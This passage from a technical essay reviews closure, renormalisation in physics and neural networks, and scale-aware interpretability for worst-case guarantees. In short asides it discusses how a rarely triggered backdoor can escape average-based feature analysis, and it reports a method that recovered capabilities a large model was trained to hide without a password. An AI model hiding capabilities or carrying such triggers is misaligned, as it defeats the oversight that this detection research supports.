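They also define causal closure, which concerns control. They group detailed histories that lead to the same predictions for Z, then group coarse histories in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups correspond one to one, so the coarse histories preserve every distinction that matters for Z's future. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. *Emergence* (2025) illustrates the idea with software, since changing a program reliably controls a computer whatever its individual electrons are doing.

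Computational closure is weaker, requiring only that merging states in the simplest predictive model of X gives the simplest predictive model of Z. When Z depends only on the current state of X, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse isn't true.

One of their examples is a Hopfield network, an early model of memory with n neurons that are each +1 or −1. If the network stores patterns p¹, p² and so on, the weight between neurons i and j is (1/n) Σ_μ pᵢ^μ pⱼ^μ. The total input to neuron j is then

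Σᵢ wᵢⱼXᵢ = Σ_μ pⱼ^μ Z^μ

where Z^μ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ^μ Xᵢ measures the similarity between the current state and pattern μ. The similarities determine the probabilities for every neuron's next state. With five stored patterns and a thousand neurons, five numbers therefore predict their own future as well as the full state would.

That network is closed because of how its designers chose the weights, and a language model has no such guarantee. The theory also assumes that a process's rules stay the same over time, while a transformer has different weights in each layer. Closure would still be a useful standard for SAE latents, but they would meet it from one layer to the next only if the reconstruction errors carried no information about later latents. The disruption that Marks and colleagues caused by removing those errors suggests that their latents fall well short of this standard.

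A description can also be trivially closed, either because it assigns the same value to every state or because it tracks only random noise. Rosas and colleagues identify these cases by their simplest predictive models, which have only one state. A useful coarse description must therefore predict its own future values and retain something worth predicting.

### Whether to start from the top

Some critics conclude that researchers should start with the coarse levels. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, and that such systems can rarely be understood from the bottom up. For example, meteorologists don't track every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

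They add an argument from compression. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the risky ones. They also cite poor past results. In one case, researchers spent months on a single task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

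They propose representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and uses these patterns to monitor or change a model. They argue that organisation matters more than individual parts, and note as evidence that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the general argument that neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts argues that they should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that complexity hasn't stopped biologists from trying. Potts partly accepts the complaint about interpretability's results, having found no clear case by August 2025 in which it had made AI safer.

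The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but much weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines is short because it leaves out almost everything else the model can do. Evidence from removing layers is also ambiguous, because a network with backups can keep working without a part that is normally important.

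The weather analogy needs more support. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because the current values of quantities such as temperature and pressure are nearly enough to predict their later values. Researchers don't yet know whether the same is true of a model's "honesty" direction. Steering a model with that direction doesn't settle the question, because a parasite feature can also steer a model. A top-down account is also likely to miss a narrow mechanism that overrides the general pattern on a few rare prompts, and researchers would have to examine the smaller parts to explain those cases.

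## How renormalisation works, and where networks resemble it

Renormalisation, or the renormalisation group (RG), is a method physicists use to work out which fine details of a system they can ignore, and how the description changes when they do. It repeats two steps. Coarse-graining replaces many variables with fewer. Rescaling then changes the units of measurement so that physicists can compare the coarser system with the original.

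### A chain of magnets

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is

p(s) ∝ exp(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …))

The coupling K sets how strongly neighbouring spins tend to align. At K = 0 they are independent, and at large K long runs of spins point the same way.

To coarse-grain the chain, we keep s₁, s₃, s₅ and so on, and sum the probabilities over both values of every spin in between. The spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so its two values contribute

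e^{K(s₁+s₃)} + e^{−K(s₁+s₃)}

This equals e^{2K} + e^{−2K} if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would favour agreement by a factor of e^{2K′}. The two are equivalent if e^{2K′} = (e^{2K} + e^{−2K})/2, which is the same as

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

In this chain, tanh K is the average product of two neighbouring spins, and (tanh K)² is the average product of two spins two places apart. Those spins are now neighbours, so their new coupling has to produce the correlation they already had.

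The remaining spins are twice as far apart as before. Rescaling makes this distance the new unit of length and gives another Ising chain, with K′ in place of K. Starting from K = 1, the coupling changes as follows.

| Distance between neighbours, in original units | Coupling | Average product of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

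Each coarser chain is described in the same form as the original, but with different numbers. It gives exactly the right probabilities for the spins that remain, and no row of the table is a more fundamental description of those spins than any other.

Most systems are harder to renormalise. On a two-dimensional grid, for example, summing over half of the spins creates new couplings between more distant spins and among groups of four. The list of couplings grows with every round, so physicists have to approximate.

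### Fixed points, relevance and universality

The sequence of couplings is called a flow, and a value that stays the same from one round to the next is a fixed point. The chain's two fixed points are K = 0, where the spins are independent, and K = ∞, where they all agree. Any finite coupling flows toward zero, so at large enough scales every such chain looks like a row of independent spins.

When K is large but finite, t = e^{−2K} measures how far the chain is from perfect agreement, and each round roughly doubles it. Physicists call a departure from a fixed point relevant if it grows in this way, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it does neither. Near K = 0, a coupling of 0.1 becomes about 0.01 after one round, so this departure is irrelevant. Relevance therefore depends on the fixed point, and an irrelevant quantity can still affect small-scale behaviour.

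A two-dimensional grid has another fixed point. Distant regions look independent when the coupling is below about 0.44 and tend to agree when it is above. At exactly this critical value, the flow leads to this fixed point, where the grid has similar patterns at every magnification. Correlations there fall with distance as a power law, which has no characteristic length.

Different systems can flow to the same fixed point, a phenomenon physicists call universality. Repeated sums of random numbers are an example. Each round adds independent random numbers with an average of zero in pairs, then divides each sum by √2. Adding is the coarse-graining, and dividing is the rescaling that keeps the variance constant. Each round also halves the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much the tails differ from those of a bell curve. The excess kurtosis starts at −2 for coin tosses scored +1 and −1, and at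 6 for the waiting times between random events, shifted to average zero. After ten rounds, the values are about −0.002 and 0.006, and both sums closely follow the same bell curve.

The bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is the fixed point, and the original shapes of the distributions are irrelevant. The average is relevant, because a small nonzero average grows by a factor of √2 each round.

### What counts as scale in a network

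A neural network has no obvious scale like the distance between spins in a magnet, so anyone comparing the two has to choose what to coarse-grain. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, recommend asking what the scale is, which description the renormalisation flow starts from, and whether the flow makes anything easier to calculate. Researchers have answered these questions very differently.

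| Setting | Variables | What each round removes | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked Boltzmann machines | Units that represent the data | One layer of units | An exact identity, but an analogy for what training does |
| Random networks | Statistics of activations | The previous layer | Exact at infinite width, approximate otherwise |
| Bayesian learning | A probability distribution over models | Some of the data | A formal correspondence |
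| Very wide trained networks | Components of the output function | Components the network can't learn from its data | A calculation in an idealised limit |

The direction of the flow can differ too. In the Bayesian version, removing data leads from the true model back to a random network. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, resemble renormalisation run backwards because they restore detail step by step. Jefferson and colleagues knew of no work on the Bayesian version that had analytically predicted how well networks generalise.

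### The dispute over an exact mapping

In one of the earliest links between the fields, a renormalisation scheme for quantum systems became a learning algorithm, according to the review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020). Mehta and Schwab made the more influential comparison in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014). They studied restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks of two-valued units. Visible units v hold data, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and connect to hidden units h. The probability of each joint state is proportional to e^{−E(v,h)}, where E is an energy function. Training adjusts E until the distribution of the visible units matches that of the data as closely as possible. Researchers can then stack these machines, using the hidden units of one as data for the next.

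The physicist Leo Kadanoff had devised a renormalisation method with similar ingredients. It couples the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h through a function T(v, h), then sums over v to get a description of h alone. If the data have probability p(v) ∝ e^{−H(v)}, this description is proportional to

Σ_v e^{T(v,h) − H(v)}

Mehta and Schwab set T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). The two H terms cancel, leaving Σ_v e^{−E(v,h)}, so the renormalised description is identical to the Boltzmann machine's description of its hidden units. If T also satisfies the trace condition, Σ_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1 for every v, the machine reproduces the data distribution exactly.

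Mehta and Schwab point out that this identity holds for any Boltzmann machine, whatever its energy function. It therefore can't show that training makes the hidden units represent large-scale features.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick objected in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that renormalisation need not preserve the data distribution. Kadanoff's method sets T so that the free energy stays the same. The free energy is −log Z, where Z is the sum of the weights of all states, and dividing each weight by Z gives that state's probability. Many distributions can have the same Z, and therefore the same free energy.

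A coin gives a small version of the counterexample. Heads and tails each have weight 1, so the total weight Z is 2. Adding a hidden coin makes four joint states. If the two states where the visible coin shows heads have weight ¾ each, and the two where it shows tails have weight ¼ each, the total is still 2, but the visible coin now lands heads three times in four.

Replying in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) agreed that preserving the free energy isn't enough and said that Kadanoff had known this. Their mapping relies on the stronger trace condition, which the counterexample violates. The condition requires the sums for heads and tails to both be 1, but for the two coins they are 1.5 and 0.5. They added that a typographical error in the 2014 paper, which presented the two conditions as equivalent, might have contributed to the misunderstanding.

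Lin and colleagues responded in a later version that the trace condition is also too weak. Any two systems that don't interact satisfy it, so a cat could count as a renormalised dog. They also argued that physicists begin by choosing which large-scale quantities to preserve, such as a magnet's overall magnetisation, whereas a network learning from unlabelled data isn't told what to preserve. The reply they were answering deals with their earlier counterexample but not with the objection that the condition is too weak. Its algebra is correct, but the trace condition alone doesn't make the hidden units a useful summary.

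Mehta and Schwab's experiment offers some evidence that training can do this. They trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on simulated 40 × 40 Ising grids with a coupling of 0.408, close to the critical value. Although the network had no built-in information about which spins were neighbours, each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins. The blocks were larger in higher layers, much as they are at later steps when physicists repeatedly replace blocks of spins with single spins.

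However, the researchers had chosen to make each layer smaller than the last, and a penalty on the weights encouraged each unit to use few spins. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a sparse model of these data would probably group them into blocks anyway. The researchers also didn't check whether the couplings between hidden units changed from layer to layer as renormalisation predicts. The result is suggestive for magnets, but applying it to deep learning in general is an analogy.

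### Following activations from layer to layer

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), treat a network's depth as the scale. They track how the statistics of activations change from layer to layer in a network with random weights, and call this change *representation group flow*, which shares the abbreviation "RG flow" with renormalisation group flow.

A very wide ReLU network shows how such a flow works. Suppose each layer has N neurons and random weights with variance c/N. The ReLU sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so each layer multiplies the variance of its inputs by c/2. At c = 2 the variance stays constant. At c = 1.8, 50 layers reduce it to 0.5% of its original value, and at c = 2.2 they increase it about 117-fold. A departure from c = 2 is therefore relevant, so deep networks need a carefully chosen c.

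Neurons in the same layer of a real network influence each other's statistics, and the size of this effect depends on the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio is 0.05 for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. The effect disappears at infinite width. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) describes this limit as a fixed point that is generally unstable, so departures from it grow with depth. Networks with different activation functions can also converge to the same statistics, a form of universality.

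The infinite-width equations are mathematical results, and the corrections for finite width are a systematic approximation. Depth is a scale only in a looser sense, because the network itself transforms the activations and a later layer may have as many neurons as an earlier one. The flow describes a population of random networks, so it can explain what an architecture tends to learn but doesn't identify the parts of a particular trained model.

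### Kernels and their modes

Another approach uses the functions a network computes. An infinitely wide network with random weights computes a random function whose outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Such a function is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel C(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs for inputs x and x′, so a large value means the untrained network tends to produce similar outputs for the two inputs.

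The kernel's eigenmodes are patterns of output that vary independently. Mode φₖ has eigenvalue λₖ if averaging C(x, x′)φₖ(x) over the data gives λₖφₖ(x′). Suppose there are only two inputs, equally common, whose outputs each have a variance of 1 and have a covariance of 0.8. The mode (1, 1) moves both outputs in the same direction and has eigenvalue (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The mode (1, −1) moves them in opposite directions and has eigenvalue (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1.

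These eigenvalues determine what the network can learn from P training examples. Let κ be the ridge parameter, which sets how much error the fit tolerates. When κ and P are both large, the trained network on average reproduces a fraction

λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of the target function's component along mode k. With κ/P = 0.1, it learns 90% of the shared mode in the example and 50% of the opposing one. Ten times as much data raises these figures to 99% and 91%. A mode whose eigenvalue is far below κ/P is practically unlearnable.

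Jefferson and colleagues therefore coarse-grain by removing the modes with the smallest eigenvalues first. The removed modes still matter, because variation that the network can't resolve looks like noise in the training data. If the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables across the data, the effect is simple. The ridge parameter increases by the sum of the removed eigenvalues:

κ_new = κ + Σ_removed λₖ

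For instance, removing modes with eigenvalues 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 raises κ from 0.10 to 0.16. The flow stops when it reaches the first learnable mode. If the modes depend weakly on one another, the added noise differs from input to input, so a single number no longer describes it.

The calculation also bears on scaling laws, the observation that a network's error often falls as a power of the amount of training data. In fits to many real datasets, the eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ ∝ k^{−(1+α)}. If the target function follows the same law and κ is fixed, the error falls as P^{−α/(1+α)}. When κ starts at zero, so that all the effective noise comes from removed modes, a rough version of the renormalisation argument gives P^{−α}, which agrees with an earlier result that other researchers derived without renormalisation. Both exponents follow from the power-law spectrum only within the idealised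 model.

### Renormalising a learning curve

Jefferson and colleagues removed modes but did not rescale the remaining ones, so they couldn't classify departures from the Gaussian process as relevant or irrelevant. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel added the rescaling in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025). They considered a wide network with a single output, trained on squared error with noisy gradient descent and weight decay until its statistics settle. Its kernel eigenvalues fall as k^{−(1+α)}, and the squared components of its target function fall as k^{−(1+β)}.

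They then added a weak interaction proportional to

U(Σₖ (fₖ − yₖ)²)²

where fₖ and yₖ are the components of the network's output and the target along mode k. This term can represent the effect of finite width or a change in the loss function. It makes the error in one mode affect the others, which doesn't happen in the Gaussian process.

One round might remove the upper half of the modes and relabel each remaining mode k as 2k, so that the numbering again runs up to the original maximum. Without the interaction, this multiplies the ratio P/κ by 2^{1+α}, so the ratio is relevant.

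Relabelling modes 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 4 and 6 creates a problem because it leaves gaps between them. In a very large magnet, the possible wavelengths are so close together that physicists can treat them as continuous. Peraza Coppola and colleagues construct a similar continuous version of the network's modes. But the interaction squares each mode's error, which pairs the mode with itself. In the continuous version, it instead pairs modes less than about one unit apart, and relabelling stretches this distance to two units.

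The effect of the stretching depends on what the interaction acts on. Doubling the distance contributes an extra factor of two for average errors, which change smoothly from mode to mode, but not for random fluctuations, which are independent in different modes. The interaction therefore has a scaling interval, a range of exponents from γ − 1 to γ, instead of a single growth rate. In the simplest case, where β = 1 + α, γ equals 2β. With α = 0.2, the exponents run from 1.4 to 2.4, so each halving of the modes multiplies the interaction's effects by between 2.6 and 5.3. The interaction is relevant because the whole interval is above zero.

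A relevant interaction should make networks differ more as the flow continues, but the amount of data determines where the flow stops. The last learnable mode is at about k = (P/κ)^{1/(1+α)}. With more data, more modes are learnable, so fewer rounds are needed to remove the rest and the interaction grows less. Networks with different values of U therefore all approach the Gaussian process as data increases, a form of universality.

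The corrections from the interaction can fade very slowly as the amount of data, P, grows. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values used in the simulations, the Gaussian part of the loss contains terms that fall as P^{−0.25} and P^{−0.17}, while the slowest correction from the interaction falls as P^{−0.33}. The ratio of this correction to the slower Gaussian term falls only as P^{−1/6}, so reducing it tenfold requires a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections may be significant for any realistic dataset.

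Their simulations support the calculation within its own setting. The renormalised theory predicted the average error and the variance in each mode better than a theory that ignored the interaction or one that included it only to first order. The largest discrepancies were near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes. In another test, cutting the training set from 1,000 examples to 500 increased the errors, and changing κ and U according to the flow equations brought the errors in the shared modes back to their original size. For the learning curves, however, they compared a numerical solution of the theory with approximate formulas from the same theory, which doesn't test the predicted curves against trained networks.

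The results have not been shown to hold for neural networks in general. The derivation assumes strong regularisation, under which it predicts the same error on training and test data. It also drops a six-way interaction that the coarse-graining creates, and relies on a property of the modes that the researchers checked only numerically.

The resemblance to magnets is also incomplete. In the Ising chain, the same rule applies in every round, but here the rule depends on how far the coarse-graining has gone. The flow therefore has no ordinary fixed point like the one that describes a two-dimensional magnet at its critical coupling.

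The modes also differ from the units that interpretability researchers look for, such as latents and circuits, which are part of what a particular network has learned. The architecture and the data distribution determine the modes before training starts, and at infinite width training doesn't change them. Methods for interpreting trained models need their own definition of scale, and according to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), each method so far defines scale and relevance differently.

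## Renormalisation as a method of interpretation

Most of this physics describes idealised networks or whole populations of networks. In February 2026, Lauren Greenspan and 11 co-authors, including Jefferson, Maiti and Rosas, proposed using renormalisation to interpret particular trained models. Their paper, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, followed a March 2025 roadmap from PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation now called Principles of Intelligence.

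Greenspan and colleagues call their approach scale-aware interpretability. Its unit is an effective description, a reduced set of variables that predicts a chosen behaviour, at a chosen scale, to within a stated error. Researchers using this approach ask whether a feature is relevant, meaning that changing it noticeably changes the chosen behaviour, whereas researchers looking for atoms ask whether it can be split further. Relevance depends on the behaviour chosen, so an "Einstein" latent might be relevant to which surname a model writes next but irrelevant to whether the model treats a passage as scientific.

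The paper anticipates a rich analogy with renormalisation in physics rather than an exact correspondence, and it doesn't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense physicists use.

### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

Implicit renormalisation is what a network does to its data. Explicit renormalisation is what an analyst does to the network.

Diffusion models are the clearest implicit case of renormalisation, with the noise level as the scale. Greenspan and colleagues cite experiments by Sclocchi and colleagues, who added noise to an image and had a model remove it. Beyond a critical amount of noise, the model no longer recovered the original kind of object. So the noise level measurably separates coarse from fine information.

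Although a language model isn't trained to coarse-grain along a preset scale, it has to track slow variables, such as the topic and the speaker, alongside fast ones, such as grammar. An artificial grammar makes this easier to study. In a simple case, a top symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and a third round gives eight tokens. Neighbouring tokens often have the same parent, while the first and last share only the top symbol. Cagnetta and Wyart found that a network trained on a limited amount of such text behaves as if it had a short context window, because it learns only the correlations between nearby tokens.

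This is an implicit cutoff, a limit on the structure that the network has resolved. A physicist would find it odd, because the network misses the large-scale structure and keeps the fine detail. The direction of the flow is also open to question. The 2025 roadmap described learning as a flow towards finer detail. Ari Brill, a co-author of the 2026 paper, asked whether it should run the other way, since a network generalises by discarding details that don't affect the answer. Both descriptions could be right about different processes, because training adds distinctions while a single pass through a classifier removes them.

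An analyst sets an explicit cutoff by choosing how many principal components to keep, how many clusters to sort neurons into, or how many latents an SAE has. Greenspan and colleagues want this cutoff to be no finer than the network's implicit one. A coarser description is acceptable, but a finer one would describe distinctions the network never learned.

### Dictionary size as a scale

The paper's main example of explicit renormalisation is the width of an SAE. As the dictionary grows, a "scientist" latent splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and others, much as a magnet shows more detail at higher resolution. If this comparison holds, feature splitting is an expected result of changing scale rather than a defect, and the right dictionary size depends on the level of detail wanted.

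Ordinary SAEs don't fit the comparison with renormalisation well. In the Ising chain, one formula gives the coarse coupling from the fine one. No such formula connects two separately trained SAEs, and Leask and colleagues found latents in larger SAEs that combined several latents from smaller ones. Latents also don't always change in one direction as the dictionary grows. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the general latent for the prefix "a" stopped responding to many of its words in a middle-sized dictionary and recovered in the largest. This suggests that something other than resolution was changing, and Peng and colleagues' explanation was that the number of active latents had been too low.

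Greenspan and colleagues list SAE dimension among the hyperparameters that are not scales in their sense, which they call control parameters. They suspect that a natural scale, if one exists, will combine several of the quantities researchers can now track. Nested dictionaries such as Matryoshka SAEs do put coarse and fine latents in one fixed order, but the analyst still chooses the dictionary sizes.

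### What a scheme takes in and returns

A renormalisation scheme for a network needs candidate features, a scale and one or more observables. The features can be latents, kernel modes, circuits or anything else computed from the network's internals. The scale orders them from coarse to fine and has a cutoff. The observables are measurable quantities that the coarser description must preserve, each within a set error tolerance.

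The method should produce a smaller set of features, rank them by relevance, and bound how much the discarded features can affect the observables. The table compares the list for the chain of magnets with one possible version for a language model.

| Part of the scheme | Chain of magnets | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | Spins | SAE latents |
| Scale | Distance along the chain | Not settled |
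| Observable | Correlation between distant spins | Probability of a harmful answer |
| Error budget | Zero | One percentage point, say |
| Smaller set of features | Every eighth spin | A few hundred latents |
| Bound on what was dropped | Zero, because the method is exact | Unknown |

Coarse-graining repeated indefinitely would eventually leave only noise, so Greenspan and colleagues end the flow at the level of the observables, which are the quantities researchers care about measuring, such as task performance or a safety-relevant behaviour. A scheme is therefore only as good as the measurement. Some observables, such as the probability of the next token, are easy to write down, but there is no agreed formula for deception.

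### Separation of scales as an inequality

The bound is what distinguishes this proposal from other ways of simplifying a network. Greenspan and colleagues call the property behind it separation of scales. Let h be an activation vector, V the subspace that the scheme has classified as irrelevant, and X the observable. Their condition, which they give in words, amounts to

|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε for every δ in V with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

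No change of size r or less within V can move X by more than ε. The size limit matters because a direction that is harmless at ordinary strengths may have a large effect at larger ones. Closure concerns whether the discarded detail would improve predictions, whereas the inequality sets a numerical limit on the change in X and must hold for rare cases as well as typical ones.

A small example shows how far apart typical and rare cases can be. Suppose the observable depends on a coarse variable c and a fine variable f through

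X = c + 100 × ReLU(f − 5)

If f stays between −1 and 1 on a million ordinary texts, removing it changes nothing on any of them. A method that ranks features by variance or average effect would discard f. But an unusual input that produces f = 6 raises X by 100. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, could work this way.

As with the subcomponents of a weight matrix, many tiny changes can do far more damage when they are all in the same direction than when their directions are random and they mostly cancel.

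Greenspan and colleagues therefore distinguish a strict bound from a weaker probabilistic one, which they consider reasonably achievable. The probabilistic bound requires the coarse variables to summarise the finer ones beneath them well enough that the remaining detail in one part of the network is nearly independent of distant parts.

Researchers can test the inequality by fixing V, r and ε, using an optimiser to search for the most harmful δ, and checking whether X moves by more than ε. One counterexample refutes the guarantee, but a failed search doesn't prove it, because a longer search might find one. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a similar adversarial test of parameter decomposition, removing pieces of the weights instead of changing activations, and found almost 50 times as much damage when they searched 16 times as long.

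A proof can give a limit too loose to be useful. Suppose we can show that each block of a transformer enlarges a difference between two activation vectors by a factor of at most 1.5. After 40 blocks, this guarantees only that the difference has grown by a factor of at most 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, even if the true effect is tiny. Tighter limits are possible, but they require knowing much more about the network.

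When a scheme fails its test, Greenspan and colleagues suggest looking for a wrong choice of scale, a badly placed cutoff, a measure of relevance that doesn't fit the task, or a feature that only seemed irrelevant. This advice is useful for repairing a method, but it also makes the general idea hard to refute, because supporters can attribute any single failure to the particular scheme.

### A kernel that finds known features

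The most concrete result so far comes from another of the co-authors. Jennifer Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used the gradients of a trained network to look for features. The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, compares two inputs x and x′ by

K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ)

where f is one of the network's outputs and the sum runs over all its weights W_μ. The kernel is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. A small training step that raises the output for x′ would then raise it for x too.

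Each eigenvector of this kernel assigns a number to every input in a dataset, as a feature does. Suppose a network has two weights and three inputs. The outputs for the first two inputs depend only on the first weight, and the output for the third depends only on the second. Each output has a slope of 1 in the weight it depends on. The kernel is 1 between the first two inputs and 0 between either of them and the third. Its top eigenvector is (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is nonzero only for the two inputs that depend on the same weight.

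This kernel depends on what a particular network has learned, unlike the kernel of an infinitely wide random network. But the theory behind the neural tangent kernel applies when training barely changes the weights, which isn't true of the networks Lin studied. Lin presents the method as a theoretically motivated conjecture that needs experimental testing.

Lin first trained a small network with 512 hidden neurons to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Earlier research had worked out the algorithm such networks learn. The first layer computes waves in a and in b, such as cos(2πka/29), for each frequency k from 1 to 14. The second layer combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. Each of these four sets contains 28 waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

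The kernel's eigenvalues fall steeply after the 56th and again after the 112th, and 56 is the size of two families. Lin compared a group of eigenvectors with a family by adding up the squared dot products between them. For a family of 28, a score of 28 means the eigenvectors span the whole family. Lin did the same for a one-layer transformer, which uses only a few frequencies that vary with the random seed. The transformer used two frequencies in the run shown in the table, so a perfect score is 4.

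| Network and eigenvectors | Known features | Overlap | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, first 56 | Waves in a | 27.54 of 28 | 1.83 |
| Small network, next 56 | Waves in a + b | 26.53 of 28 | 1.80 |
| Transformer, MLP input matrix, top 5 | Sums of matching waves in a and b | 3.89 of 4 | 0.14 |
| Transformer, output matrix, top 5 | Waves in a + b | 3.97 of 4 | 0.14 |

Some of these very close matches are less informative than they look. The waves in a and b were already present in the small network's kernel before training. The kernel's first-layer part contains the dot product of the two inputs, which is zero unless the pairs have the same a or the same b, and that symmetry alone produces the waves. For the transformer's output matrix, Lin's formulas reduce the kernel to dot products between activation vectors. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of the activations,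 apart from centring, so the gradients add no information there.

The waves in a + b in the small network are better evidence, because they appeared during training. The network first memorised its training examples. Between epochs 75 and 100, it abruptly learned to solve new ones, a change known as grokking. The overlap with the waves in a + b rose most steeply around the start of this change.

The same experiment shows why eigenvalues are an imperfect measure of relevance. The apparent natural cutoff, at the steep drop after the 56th eigenvalue, would keep the waves in a and in b but discard the waves in a + b, which produce the answer. The remaining waves are not enough because a network cannot add modulo 29 by giving each possible answer one score that depends on a plus another that depends on b.

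Lin also ran Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, on 1,024 passages from children's stories. Lin tested whether any of the kernel's top 25 directions in each layer matched grammatical features of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb, and compared them with the top 25 principal components of each layer's activations. Lin chose the best direction for each feature on half the passages and scored it on the other half by AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. The kernel's directions scored higher on every feature except the third person, 13 of the 14, with 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns and 0.799 against 0.718 for plurals.

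The margins are modest and the baseline is weak. Lin judged 65,000 tokens too few to train an SAE and so did not compare the kernel with one. The kernel has the advantage of needing so little data, but whether it finds better features than an SAE is untested.

All these results were correlations, but by mid-2026 there was some causal evidence. According to *PIRAMID*, a progress report from a new division of Principles of Intelligence, removing the weight directions corresponding to the a + b waves reduced the modular-addition network's accuracy far more than removing an equal number of random directions. No similar test on a language model has appeared.

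### What exists besides the kernel

Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition led to SAEs as a practical tool within about a year, and Greenspan and colleagues' programme aims to repeat this progression for renormalisation. It proposes two things that do not yet exist: a toy model of renormalisation, which would show how features combine and coarsen with scale, and a general renormalisation tool, which would extract descriptions at several scales from real models.

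As part of the groundwork for a toy model, Brill has built artificial data with a known hierarchy, because researchers can only check whether a tool has found the right hierarchy if they know it in advance. The data come from percolation, a model of how randomly connected sites join into clusters. At a critical density of connections, clusters of every size appear, and their sizes follow a power law. Each cluster becomes a branching set of points in a high-dimensional space. A binary tree of hidden variables divides the cluster into subclusters, and these variables determine the value that a network has to predict for each point. Percolation theory fixes the statistics of the data, so researchers don't have to tune them to get a convenient result. In 2026 Brill's team replaced an approximate method of generating the clusters with an exact one.

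Brill points out that even in this controlled setting, many hidden hierarchies are in principle consistent with the same cluster. A method that uses only the positions of the points is therefore not guaranteed to recover the hierarchy that generated the data. It would also need information from the prediction task or from the network itself.

Berman and Stapleton have suggested using tokenisation to define a scale for language. Common tokenisers start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair, so "t" and "h" become "th", and later "the". Each merge gives a slightly coarser description of the text. This scale is clearly defined, unlike most of the other candidates. But it coarse-grains the text before it reaches the network, and changing the number of merges normally means training a new network, so it doesn't yet provide a way to simplify an existing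 one.

The 2026 paper also mentions forthcoming probabilistic SAEs, which are meant to learn hierarchical features. *Introducing PIRAMID* did not include them when it described recent work in July 2026. Outside the group, *Fruit of Preterition*, a personal blog post, sketches a way to sort the eNTK and similar kernels into overlapping groups, using a gap in the spectrum to set the scale.

Causal Perturbative Elicitation, the tool that has made the most progress on large models, does not use a scale. It searches for small, rank-one changes to a model's weights that strongly affect its behaviour. *PIRAMID* reports that, with fewer than 64 prompts, it recovered 85% of the performance that a 70-billion-parameter model had been trained to hide unless the prompt contained a password. The method forgoes a complete decomposition so that it can work with less data and on larger models. It can reveal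 that something important is hidden, but it can't bound the effect of whatever it failed to find, and separation of scales requires that bound.

*Introducing PIRAMID* also avoids naming a fundamental unit of neural computation. Its working assumption is that relevant structure may be local features, circuits, phases of training or directions in the weights, and that no fixed level of description captures all of it.

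### Objections

Physicists can safely discard fine detail because influence usually fades with distance. In the Ising chain with a coupling of 1, the average product of two spins is 0.76 for neighbours and 0.004 for spins 20 places apart. Neurons in a layer have no distance between them, so nothing guarantees a similar decay. Greenspan and colleagues reply that researchers can define closeness in other ways, for example by position in the text or by a kernel that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. But in one of their examples, two equivalent descriptions of the same critical magnet share a renormalisation flow that is local in the first description and non-local in the second. The flow is consistent in both, but it is easy to interpret only in the local one. A poor choice of distance could therefore leave researchers with a correct description that they cannot interpret.

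Distance in the text is an especially doubtful basis for renormalising a transformer, because an attention head can copy information from thousands of tokens away. Physicists do apply renormalisation to systems with long-range interactions, but in a magnet, for example, the strength of those interactions normally follows a fixed rule. The strength of attention between two tokens depends on what the text contains, so they may be strongly connected in one document and unconnected in the next. A scheme for transformers would probably need a measure of distance that changes with the input, and nobody has proposed one that works.

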